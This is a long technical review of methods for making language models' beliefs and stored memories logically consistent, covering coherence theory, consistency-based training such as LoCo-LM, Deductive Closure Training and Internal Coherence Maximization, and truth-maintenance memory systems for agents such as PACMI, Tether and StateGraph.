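Huntsman and Thomas suggest that their method makes it feasible to put a coherence theory of truth into practice, with established facts fixed in advance. Under such a theory, a belief is true because it fits into a coherent set. According to Erik Olsson's entry *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern coherence theorists typically make the weaker claim that coherence justifies beliefs, and many also take it as a sign of truth.

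Coherence is evidence of truth only when the sources of the beliefs are individually credible and independent of one another. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. A witness names the right person 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. After one witness, the probability that the named suspect is guilty is 40%. If a second, independent witness names the same person, it rises to 80%. If the second witness merely repeats the first, it stays at 40%. If both witnesses pick from all ten suspects at random, it is 10% even when they agree.

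Even then, no general coherence score can guarantee what its supporters hoped, that a more coherent set of reports always deserves more confidence when everything else is equal. Bovens and Hartmann prove in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that no ranking of sets by coherence has this property. Two sets of three statements illustrate how such a ranking can fail. Each set has a 5% prior probability that all three statements are true. In the first set, there is a 20% probability that exactly one is false and a 75% probability that all are false. In the second, there is a 95% probability that exactly two are false. Independent sources then report that all three statements in each set are true.

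| How often sources affirm a false statement, relative to a true one | First set: all three true | Second set: all three true |
|---|---|---|
| one tenth as often | 71% | 84% |
| half as often | 21% | 17% |

The second set deserves more confidence when the sources are reliable, and the first does when they are unreliable. A ranking that puts either set higher will therefore be wrong for some sources.

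Olsson reached a similar conclusion with a different proof. Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, dispute both results and point to ways a defender of coherence could escape them. Their reply concerns whether coherence can be a sign of truth under suitable conditions, so it gives no reason to trust agreement between sources that copy each other.

On familiar subjects, a strong language model's individual answers are credible. Independence is harder to satisfy because the answers all come from one set of weights, so a mistake in one may make a matching mistake in another more likely. The experiments with constraint solvers suggest that whether mistakes are independent varies from case to case. In BeliefBank, Macaw's mistakes were often odd and unrelated to each other, which helped the solver distinguish them from correct answers.

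REFLEX has the model generate premises to support a given statement, so some of their agreement with it results from how they were generated. This may be why REFLEX made answers more consistent but hardly more accurate. Maieutic Prompting reduces this bias by collecting reasons for both answers, though the same model still evaluates them.

Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Dies and colleagues found that the same beliefs tended to be unusually fragile across models, even after accounting for confidence. The correlations were modest (medians between 0.23 and 0.31) and could partly reflect the shared test sentences and probing method.

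Agents that see each other's answers are even less independent. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told a small Qwen model how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. The model's chance of accepting a plausible claim reached 50% when three expert peers had accepted it, compared with about nine unreliable peers. The model therefore took its peers' credibility into account, but nothing in the prompt showed whether they had reached their views independently.

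Banerjee and Moghaddas then simulated groups of 30 such agents and added some that never gave up the claim. Once the whole group had accepted it, the agents kept believing it even after the researchers removed these permanent believers. A poll at that point would show 30 agents in agreement but provide far less evidence than 30 separate judgements.

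## Training a model to satisfy the constraints

A solver has to run again for every new question and does not fix the model itself. The alternative is to train the model until its own answers satisfy the rules. One way to do this is to train with a penalty that falls smoothly as the answers come closer to satisfying the rules. A count of broken rules cannot serve as this penalty, because a small change to the weights usually flips no answers and leaves the count the same. Another way is to work out a consistent set of labels first and then train the model on them in the usual way.

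### Semantic loss

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines a smooth penalty for any logical formula:

semantic loss = −log(probability that the formula is true)

The probability comes from weighted model counting, with the statements treated as independent. The paper proves that this is the only definition that meets a few intuitive requirements. The loss depends only on which assignments satisfy the formula, so a rule and its contrapositive get the same penalty.

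Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to A, "a sparrow is a bird", and 0.4 to B, "a sparrow has feet". Three combinations of truth values satisfy "if A then B", with probabilities of 0.36 (both true), 0.04 (only B true) and 0.06 (both false). The rule therefore holds with probability 0.46, and the loss is −log 0.46, or 0.78.

Training follows the gradient, which measures how a small change in each probability affects the loss. Raising P(B) by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.020, and lowering P(A) by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.013. Training therefore pushes up the model's probability that the sparrow has feet, but also pushes down its probability that the sparrow is a bird. If P(A) fell to zero, the loss would be zero whatever the value of P(B).

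The starting beliefs determine which push is stronger. Measured in log-odds, the push on B is P(B) ÷ (1 − P(A)) times as strong as the push on A. Here that factor is 4, so training would mostly correct the answer about feet. If P(B) were 0.05, the factor would be 0.5, and training would mostly weaken the true belief that a sparrow is a bird. Like a MaxSAT solver, training with this loss tends to change the belief the model holds less firmly.

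Calanzone and colleagues noted in 2024 that the loss can make a model less accurate for this reason. To prevent this, they add known facts to the formula. "A is true, and if A then B" holds only when both statements are true, so its probability is 0.36 and its loss is 1.02. The loss now pushes both probabilities up. If A is known to be false, the loss pushes P(A) down and does not affect P(B).

If A is known to be true, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.4, the same as in ordinary training on two examples labelled "true". The rule supplies the label for B, so nobody has to label it by hand.

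### LoCo-LM

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) call models trained this way LoCo-LMs, for "logically consistent". They started from 1,072 BeliefBank facts about seven entities and 2,224 general rules. Applying the rules to these entities gave 14,005 specific rules, such as "if an albatross is a bird, an albatross can fly". Adding up the probabilities of all satisfying assignments can take exponential time, so they use a compiler to turn each formula into a compact network of sums and products that gives the exact probability. Compiling a formula and computing its loss takes 2.5 milliseconds.

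In the main experiment, the researchers trained Macaw-Large on the 796 facts that appear as the condition of some rule and held back the 276 that appear only as conclusions. They then tested it on BeliefBank's 85 other entities. In further runs, they trained on random samples of all 1,072 facts.

| Method | Training facts | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large unaided | none | 0.81 | 0.83 |
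| ConCoRD | none | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 796 conditions | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| LoCo-LM | 796 conditions | **0.96** | **0.99** |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | random 5% | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| LoCo-LM | random 5% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | random 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LoCo-LM | random 10% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | random 75% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LoCo-LM | random 75% | 0.95 | 0.98 |

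LoCo-LM did better than ConCoRD and took about a third less time to answer the questions, since it runs no inference model or solver. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is less clear. The F1 of 0.03 for ordinary fine-tuning came from a model that had learned to call almost every fact false, and about 90% of them are false. That model never saw the held-back conclusions, while LoCo-LM got the labels for those conclusions from the rules. With a random tenth of the facts (about 107) for training, ordinary fine-tuning matched ConCoRD's F1 and slightly beat LoCo-LM's. The rules helped most when labels were very scarce. LoCo-LM also benefits because the rules overlap with BeliefBank's answer key.

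### Combining several kinds of rule

Calanzone and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different kinds of rule. One version learned that either a statement or its written negation is true, but not both. Another learned implications with known conditions, and a third learned both kinds of rule. The combined formula covers four sentences: A, B and the negation of each. If A is known to be true, only one of the 16 possible truth assignments satisfies the formula.

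The next table gives results on the 85 test entities, averaged over four wordings of the question. The three middle columns measure consistency with the model's own answers.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | F1 | Implications | Contrapositives | Negations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 116.9 |
| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
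| Implication rules | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

The version trained only on implications scored nearly perfectly on accuracy and implications, yet it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. Only the combined version did reasonably well on every measure, though its F1 was lower. It still broke about a quarter of the implications whose conditions it believed. A solver can enforce its rules strictly within one run, but Calanzone and colleagues point out that it may give the same statement different truth values in different runs. They suggest using a solver together with training.

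Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Calanzone and colleagues' training raised perplexity by 19% to 28%, although they conclude that it does not harm fluency. Ordinary fine-tuning raised perplexity much more. They did not test other general abilities, such as coding or following instructions.

### How far the gains reach

The BeliefBank results show that training on seven entities carries over to others governed by the same rules. In another test, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 on ConceptNet facts about six broad classes, including dogs, cats and boats, then asked it about 432 narrower types. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and consistency on implications rose from 0.63 to 0.80, but consistency on contrapositives fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

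They also tested the BeliefBank-trained models on the science statements of EntailmentBank without further training. The implication-only version scored 98% for consistency. However, every statement in this test is true, so a model that accepts everything gets a perfect score. When asked for "yes" or "no", this version answered "yes" 2,557 times, never answered "no", and gave 78 invalid answers.

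The combined version scored about 69%, while the unaided model scored 87% on the shallowest reasoning trees and 63% on the deepest. The combined version accepted 79% of the statements when the options were "yes" and "no", but only 33% when they were "true" and "false", so training on statements about animals and plants had not given it stable beliefs about science.

### Deductive Closure Training

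LoCo-LM needs a list of correct rules. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, instead have the model generate related statements, much as REFLEX does, and then train it on the ones that survive a consistency check. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. The method has five steps:

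1. Take a seed statement, either from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Prompt the model for statements that follow from the seed and statements that contradict it. An optional second prompt checks these links.
3. Prompt the model for the probability that each statement is true.
4. Find the most probable set of truth values in which a true seed makes its implications true and its contradictions false.
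5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true. For true/false tests, also train it to answer "false" to the others.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the seed statement "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", 0.3 to its implication "The UK is famous for country music", and 0.8 to the contradictory statement "Country music originated in the United States". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradictory statement false, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the seed is false, the other two statements can each take their more likely value, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The program therefore labels the seed false. A MaxSAT solver with hard rules and log-odds weights would make the same choice, but comparing two products is enough here because every rule involves the seed.

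Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people and things. The model generated all the training statements.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompting with four examples | 71.7% |
| Training on seeds only | 80.0% |
| Adding implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
| Full method | 83.5% |

The consistency step added 6 points, and without it the additional statements made the results worse overall. But training on the model's own seed claims alone achieved most of the gain, and the difference between this version and the full method was not statistically significant. The same was true of pairs of claims with opposite truth values, such as whether the actor Zendaya grew up in the US or in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model accepted both fell from 34.4% to 20.4% with seeds alone and 19.2% with the full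 method.

They also compared training with repairing answers at question time. To repair answers, a program generated a small graph for each test claim and returned the claim's truth value in the most probable consistent assignment, which gave 77.7% accuracy. Training on statements generated from the same claims, without their labels, gave 85.5%. Training only on related claims, with no generated implications or contradictions, gave 84.5%. So in this test, too, most of the advantage came from fine-tuning itself.

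The deductive steps mattered more for adding new facts. After ten edits, a model fine-tuned on the new facts alone correctly answered 0.7% of questions about their consequences, such as who the prime minister's wife is once Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson. Having the model first recall related facts and then combine them with the new one raised this to 41.7%. With 1,000 edits, the best version scored 15.4%, compared with 4.1% for plain fine-tuning.

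Training on implications also helped models reverse facts. After learning who a celebrity's mother is, a model with ordinary training correctly named the mother's child 2.2% of the time, and the new method raised this to 48.3%. Reversing descriptions of people remained hard, with scores of 10.7% and 15.7% in the two directions.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a model can improve by training on its own output if it is already fairly reliable and able to use related information. Their proof covers a simplified version of the method without the consistency step. For example, suppose the model's seed answers are right at least 80% of the time, and it answers some other question correctly with probability 0.60. Training helps if seeing a correct seed answer raises that probability to at least 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75 on average. The method follows only one layer of implications, and Akyürek and colleagues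 warn that it may reinforce false beliefs that their tests did not cover.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for consistent labels across a whole dataset instead of around one seed. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives each possible set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of conflicts)

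The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels express a single concept. The conflicts are violations of simple rules. For example, two different answers to the same problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than B, then B is not better than A.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with the statements "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", each paired with its reverse. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, so there are four possible sets of labels. Predictability favors labeling both quoted statements true, because each makes the other more likely under the model's concept of harmlessness.

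Checking every possible set of labels is impossible for a large dataset, so ICM uses an approximate search. It starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels. If the new label conflicts with another, ICM tries each consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the best pair. It accepts a change that raises the score. It also sometimes accepts one that lowers the score, which helps it recover from poor early labels, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

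The conflict penalty is weak. With the usual α of 50, a conflict lowers the score only as much as a drop of a few percent in the probability of one label. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many conflicts, so the search repairs them directly.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels and compared them with the same models trained on the labels supplied with each dataset. The supplied labels were correct answers for three datasets and crowd workers' judgements for Alpaca.

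| Task | Supplied labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising true answers (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

People scored only 60% on the blog posts. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they removed the correct labels from the data files and ran the search again. One of them also replicated the findings on another model with separately written code.

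Wen and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy to mutual predictability. They see the logical rules mainly as a way to stop the search from giving every example the same label, which is easy to predict. Removing the rules made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but they were essential on Alpaca, where the search almost always did this without them.

In a larger test, ICM labelled the preferred response in each of 5,000 pairs, and an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, was trained to produce responses like those. On average it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

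ICM can only find concepts the model already has. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. It treats the pretrained model as a set of prior expectations and coherence as agreement with them. On this account, training on coherent labels should work when those expectations closely match the process that produced the data.

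### Replications and criticism in 2026

In January 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues reran the comparison on the same datasets with simpler methods. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that repeated fine-tuning with one of these methods achieved 91% to 99% of the improvement that correct labels gave, so much of ICM's benefit is available without its search. Correct labels had a larger advantage with about 30,000 training examples than with 2,000, probably because larger training runs teach a model new things as well as drawing out what it knows.

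A second paper from the group tested what happens when the data contain a more obvious pattern than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several kinds of probe and, instead of ICM, a method that had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute. That method repeatedly prompts the model with its own labels from the previous round.

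In one test, each maths problem came with a note that some character agreed with one of its two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, the task was to label political claims by factual correctness, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their truth. Such labels can be highly coherent, because the model can predict one from another, even though they track a different property from the intended one.

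The methods were also overconfident. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, they were about as confident about the value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as about the maths. This matters when people use ICM because correct labels are hard to obtain. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei), for example, applies ICM to moral judgements for that reason.

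Canavan and colleagues warn that failures may go unnoticed in the cases these methods are meant for. If a company used one of them to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss, it would have no correct labels to check the results against.

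## Keeping answers and stored memories consistent over a long interaction

Training can make a model's answers agree with each other, but it cannot account for facts that change afterwards. AI agents now keep notes for weeks and act on conclusions from much earlier work, and a note that was true when the agent wrote it can be false a month later. BeliefBank did not have to handle such changes, because its memory held answers about animals and plants, and the correct answers stayed the same from the first batch of questions to the last.

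*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes an assistant that checks a software library before publishing it and records that the library passed. The library uses an AI model that was signed with a security key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that the key is no longer valid. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library, and it does so because of its old note. No two notes contradict each other. An NLI model that compared "the library passed" with "the key is no longer valid" would rightly label them neutral, so ConCoRD would have nothing to repair.

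An agent can also throw away too much. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an audit receipt in one project becomes invalid while the finished work in another remains usable. An agent that discards both has to redo the finished work.

### Recording the reasons for a belief

A truth maintenance system stores each belief and the reasons for it. In Jon Doyle's influential 1979 design, one program does the reasoning and reports each inference to a second program, which records the reasons for the new belief, called its justification. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds and "out" otherwise. When a belief goes out, the system also labels "out" every belief that is left without a justification that holds.

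Suppose an assistant has five notes about a user, who then reports having moved to San Francisco.

| Note | Recorded reasons | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| A: The user lives in Sydney | the user's own words | out |
| B: The user's office is in central Sydney | the user's own words | in |
| C: The user takes the 8:10 train to work | A and B together | out |
| D: The user goes running at 7:00 every day | the user's own words | in |
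| E: The user needs an alarm at 6:45 | C, or D | in |

The message contradicts only A. C goes out because it depended on both A and B. E stays in because the morning run is enough to justify the alarm. B also stays in, probably wrongly, because the system can follow only recorded links, and nobody recorded that the job depended on living in Sydney.

Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it. For the alarm, these sets are {A, B} and {D}. The assistant could then work out plans for staying in Sydney alongside plans for leaving, because each conclusion is labeled with the assumptions it needs.

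With only the forward rule, "if A and B, then C", a MaxSAT solver would keep the belief that the user takes the train (C). The rule holds whenever A is false, whatever the value of C. If C has a confidence of 0.9, keeping it adds no penalty and flipping it adds a penalty of 0.9. A backward rule, "if C then A", with a weight above 0.9 would make the solver flip C and conclude that the user does not take the train. That is probably right here, but losing the reason for a belief is not generally evidence that the belief is false.

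The AGM theory of belief change, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, makes this distinction precise. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes its three operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. Contraction gives up a belief without accepting its opposite. Revision accepts a new belief and removes enough old ones to restore consistency.

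The theory also sets conditions for a rational revision. According to *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026), the agent must believe the new statement afterwards, add nothing that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the new statement together, and reach the same result however the statement is worded.

These conditions often leave open which belief to give up. Someone who learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, for example, could stop believing that Obama is American or that Trudeau is Canadian. Almeida and Casals point out that AGM theory needs an order of preference among beliefs but offers little guidance on where to get one. BeliefBank and REFLEX use the model's confidence in each belief for this purpose. Exact AGM revision is also too slow for large sets of beliefs in the worst case.

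Basic AGM theory does not record why a belief is held. "The user takes the 8:10 train" does not formally contradict "the user lives in San Francisco", so an agent that changes as few beliefs as possible may keep both. A truth maintenance system records the justification for each belief, so it drops the belief about the train when that justification fails.

### Whether models reconsider unaided

A model with the whole conversation in its context might not need a separate record of reasons. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one case, A scored 7, B scored 9, C scored 5, and B had priority. When the researchers withdrew the statement about priority, B was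 still the right answer because it had the highest score. In other cases, a candidate without priority had the highest score, so the right answer changed after the withdrawal.

Similar tests used two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter, and bAbI, which requires tracking a changing situation. Models answered either directly or after writing a short explanation.

| Task | Right before withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: explained | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: explained |
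|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |

The candidate task gives the clearest result, since every model started from the right answer. When one reason for the answer disappeared, the models often dropped the answer too. Some explanations excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two, as if giving up a belief meant accepting its opposite.

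Qwen3 14B kept the right candidate in 17% of cases and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 91%, so model size does not explain the difference. Telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average when the answer should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning helped more, with average gains of 32 to 53 points on the task the models had trained on. But training on the candidate task added only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks, so the models may have learned the pattern of that task rather than how to reconsider. Park and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

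### Checking each answer against the earlier ones

A solver outside the model can check consistency instead, as in the case-file experiments by Salla and colleagues. The model says whether the premises entail a statement, contradict it, or leave it unknown. The solver then checks a formula built from these answers, and an "unknown" adds nothing to the formula.

In one scheduling case, the model answers that two meetings can overlap. Later it answers that all overlaps respect the room's capacity, although this overlap would exceed it. The formula now has no solution, and the unsatisfiable core contains the conflicting answers. The model then proposes a repair. The program ranks repairs first by how few earlier answers they withdraw, then by whether they leave the current answer alone, and then by how simple their formula is. This ranking follows the AGM idea of changing as little as possible.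 Here, the first answer becomes "unknown". If two repair attempts fail, the program drops the new answer's condition and marks that answer "unknown".

Salla and colleagues wrote 390 case files about logical relations, schedules, policies and situations with missing information. With DeepSeek-R1, the check alone raised the share of consistent answer sets to 88%, and repair raised it to 94%. The number of answers that would have to change to restore consistency fell from 1.9 per set to 0.3. For the other four models in the main test, the share of consistent sets rose from 46–55% to 88–92%. Checking and repair took about 1.5 times as long as answering directly, while voting over 20 samples took more than 2.5 times as long.

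Repair raised average consistency across the five models to 91% when the model was shown the core and to 88% when it only had to try again. Much of the benefit therefore came from detecting the conflict, which had already raised consistency from 52% to 84%.

A model can easily be more consistent by answering "unknown" more often. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers rose by at most one point. This is hard to reconcile with the check-only version, which changes a clashing answer to "unknown". With about five questions per set, making 30% more sets consistent this way should have raised the share by about six points.

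The check also depends on the model translating its answers into formulas correctly. Two people examined a sample of 100 cases and found eight wrong translations. All eight ended as "unknown", so none produced a false certificate of consistency.

The premises in these case files never change, and they include the rules that connect the answers. If an agent's notes included the rule that a library passes only while its key is valid, the same kind of check would catch the library with the invalid key. But in a real conversation, someone first has to notice that rule and write it down.

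### TeachMe: a memory of corrections

Early memories for language models stored facts without recording what depended on them. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) introduced TeachMe, which stores users' corrections, whereas BeliefBank mostly stored the model's own answers. TeachMe uses Entailer to answer a question with a proof, so the user can see which belief to correct.

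In one dialogue, a user corrected a mistake about a magnet and a penny, similar to one that Tafjord and colleagues had imagined for Entailer. The system stored the user's two corrections in memory, that a penny is made of copper and that a magnet cannot attract copper. When the user asked about a copper pan, the system retrieved the fact about magnets and copper and answered correctly, without any change to the model's weights.

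Dalvi Mishra et al. first simulated a user who supplied the key fact whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OBQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. The same model scored 75.2% and 74.1% when it answered directly, so part of the gain recovered accuracy lost by answering through proofs. In a small test with real users, eight colleagues each corrected the system on five questions, and its score on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%.

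The program searches the memory for sentences that share words with the question, but this search often misses relevant facts. In 27 of 50 wrong answers that the researchers examined, the memory contained a relevant fact that the search didn't find. The search can also retrieve irrelevant facts that make an answer wrong. For a question about gills, it retrieved a sentence about animals navigating by magnetic patterns, and the answer changed from salmon to penguins.

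TeachMe's memory was a plain list of sentences. If a user withdrew a correction, the list would not show which stored answers depended on it. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues expected stored facts to conflict as the memory grew, and suggested a mechanism like BeliefBank's to find and repair the conflicts.

### PACMI: following links that people supplied

In autumn 2026, groups led by Yiqi Wang published three systems that apply truth maintenance to agents' notes. One of them, *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses the same example of a move from Sydney to San Francisco. When a new message arrives, a language model judges which notes it directly replaces, and the program marks these "superseded". The program then follows the links from them. A note that a superseded one supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used that note becomes "historical only". Everything else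 stays "active". PACMI deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer a question about where the user used to live.

Keeping the old text helps a system answer questions about the past. PACMI, which keeps it, answered 100% of such questions correctly, compared with 42% for a competing method that had a model rewrite notes in place.

The test had 100 cases, each with six notes, one new message and three questions. PACMI answered 99% of the 300 questions correctly, while the best competing method answered 90%. The entire difference came from questions that wrongly assumed an old fact was still true. PACMI has a separate step that detects such assumptions and adds the current fact to the model's instructions. Accuracy fell to 83% without that step.

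Following the links made much less difference. With this step turned off, errors rose from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). With only six notes per case, the model usually had the new message in its input anyway and could work out the consequences. The links might matter more in a large memory, where the new message and the affected note would rarely appear together.

PACMI also received the links from the benchmark's annotations. Every case had the same chain of three notes, so the correct labels followed directly from the links. Wang and colleagues say that PACMI's perfect score on finding affected notes shows only that the program works as designed.

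He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, also found that tracing consequences is easy once the links are known. In 64 scenarios with correct links, their program followed whole chains and found exactly the right set of affected steps every time. Looking only one link ahead succeeded in 13 scenarios. But GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain.

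In another test, on long conversations, GPT-4o extracted the links from the text. On questions where a premise had changed, the program's answers scored 0.25 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.20 for a program that only retrieved relevant passages. The two scored about the same on questions where no premise had changed.

### Tether: writing links down when the agent reaches a conclusion

The agent with the invalid key needed to connect the library to the key, but by the time the user mentioned the key, the text linking them was far back in the history. Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that this text was in view when the agent first checked the library. Their system, Tether, therefore has a language model record what each verdict depends on when it writes the verdict down.

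Before the agent reads its notes, an ordinary program follows the links through the whole store. If anything a verdict depends on has failed, or if the store contains a reference to a newer version of it, the program shows the verdict as unsettled instead of passed, and the agent has to check again. This is a contraction in the AGM sense because the program withdraws the pass without marking the verdict as failed.

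The researchers generated 60 artificial worlds of linked objects, with long simulated conversations, and asked an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to publish objects from them. The next table shows how often the agent published an object that should have failed because of one of its dependencies.

| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None; check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
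| Plain facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Plain facts, discarding all earlier verdicts after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory systems for agents. A-Mem and Graphiti did fairly well mainly because the agent rechecked most objects anyway. Discarding every earlier verdict was as safe as Tether but required about a third more checks.

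With plain facts, the agent often could not have worked out the right decision. When its notes for a request contained nothing about the failed object, it trusted the old verdict for 657 affected objects and published 645 of them. Even when both the agent and the model that wrote the notes were given the entire memory, 25% remained.

In these worlds, users stated what an object depended on in the same message that asked for the check. When the researchers put the dependency and the request in separate sessions, the model recorded only 84% of the links if the dependency came first and 66% if it came afterwards. As a result, Tether published 9.4% and 22.1% of the failing objects, respectively. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

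A weaker model also missed more. When one small Qwen model both wrote the notes and acted on them, Tether published 30% of the failing objects, compared with 78% for plain facts. A false link usually causes one unnecessary check, while a missing link leaves an outdated verdict in place. Wang and colleagues therefore advise checking everything if links may be missing and a single mistake would be unacceptable.

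Tether treats every recorded support as necessary. This works for software, where an object passes only if everything it depends on passes, but it would wrongly cancel the 6:45 alarm in the earlier example.

### StateGraph: inferring links that nobody stated

People rarely list the reasons for their plans. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to infer the links between plans and reasons from an agent's history. In their example, a user is free on Friday afternoon, so a review at 3 p.m. is possible and the agent plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon, which means they are no longer free, but doesn't mention the review.

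The StateGraph system looks for pairs of notes that might depend on each other, using cues such as a shared event or the word "because". It then asks a language model whether the second note would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. The link is strict if the second note would no longer hold, and weak if the first only contributes some support.

When a note fails, StateGraph follows the strict links to the notes that depend on it and checks each for other support. A dependent note stays current if it has other support. Otherwise, it becomes stale or must be worked out again. A note connected only by a weak link, with no other support, becomes uncertain, and the process stops there.

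*TRACE* (2026) similarly uses one model call to propose dependencies and another to confirm them. For example, a later conversation about trains should not cancel a travel plan, but a confirmed change of destination can cancel a recommendation for the old destination.

Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph with DeepSeek-v4-Flash on 50 cases they wrote. They used F1 to measure how well each system identified the notes that should no longer be relied on. CUPMem, the strongest existing memory system they tested, also looks for the consequences of a change, but it doesn't keep a lasting graph of links.

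| System | One link away | Two links | Three or more | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 72.5% | 57.8% | 42.6% | 59.5% |
| CUPMem | 75.8% | 62.9% | 49.1% | 64.3% |
| StateGraph | 82.7% | 79.3% | 75.1% | 79.5% |

Without the counterfactual question, StateGraph's overall score fell to 65.9%, and the share of notes it wrongly invalidated rose from 5.2% to 19.0%. Two notes may be about the same meeting even though the truth of one doesn't affect the truth of the other, and the question filters out many such pairs.

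The links were much less accurate than the final labels suggest. The search for candidates found only 62.5% of the true links, and the final set of links had an F1 of 61.7%. A wrong or missing link affects the main score only if it changes the status of a note that should have lost its standing or one that should have kept it, so many of these errors did not lower the test score. In a longer history, later messages might expose more of them.

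The evidence is preliminary. Each column for a particular distance covers only 10 or 15 cases, and the researchers ran no significance tests and did not record how many runs they combined. The same language model also proposes links, checks them and looks for other support, so it may repeat one mistake at all three stages. Human judgement is also an uncertain standard, since two people who labelled the types of dependency in some of the cases agreed only moderately (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).
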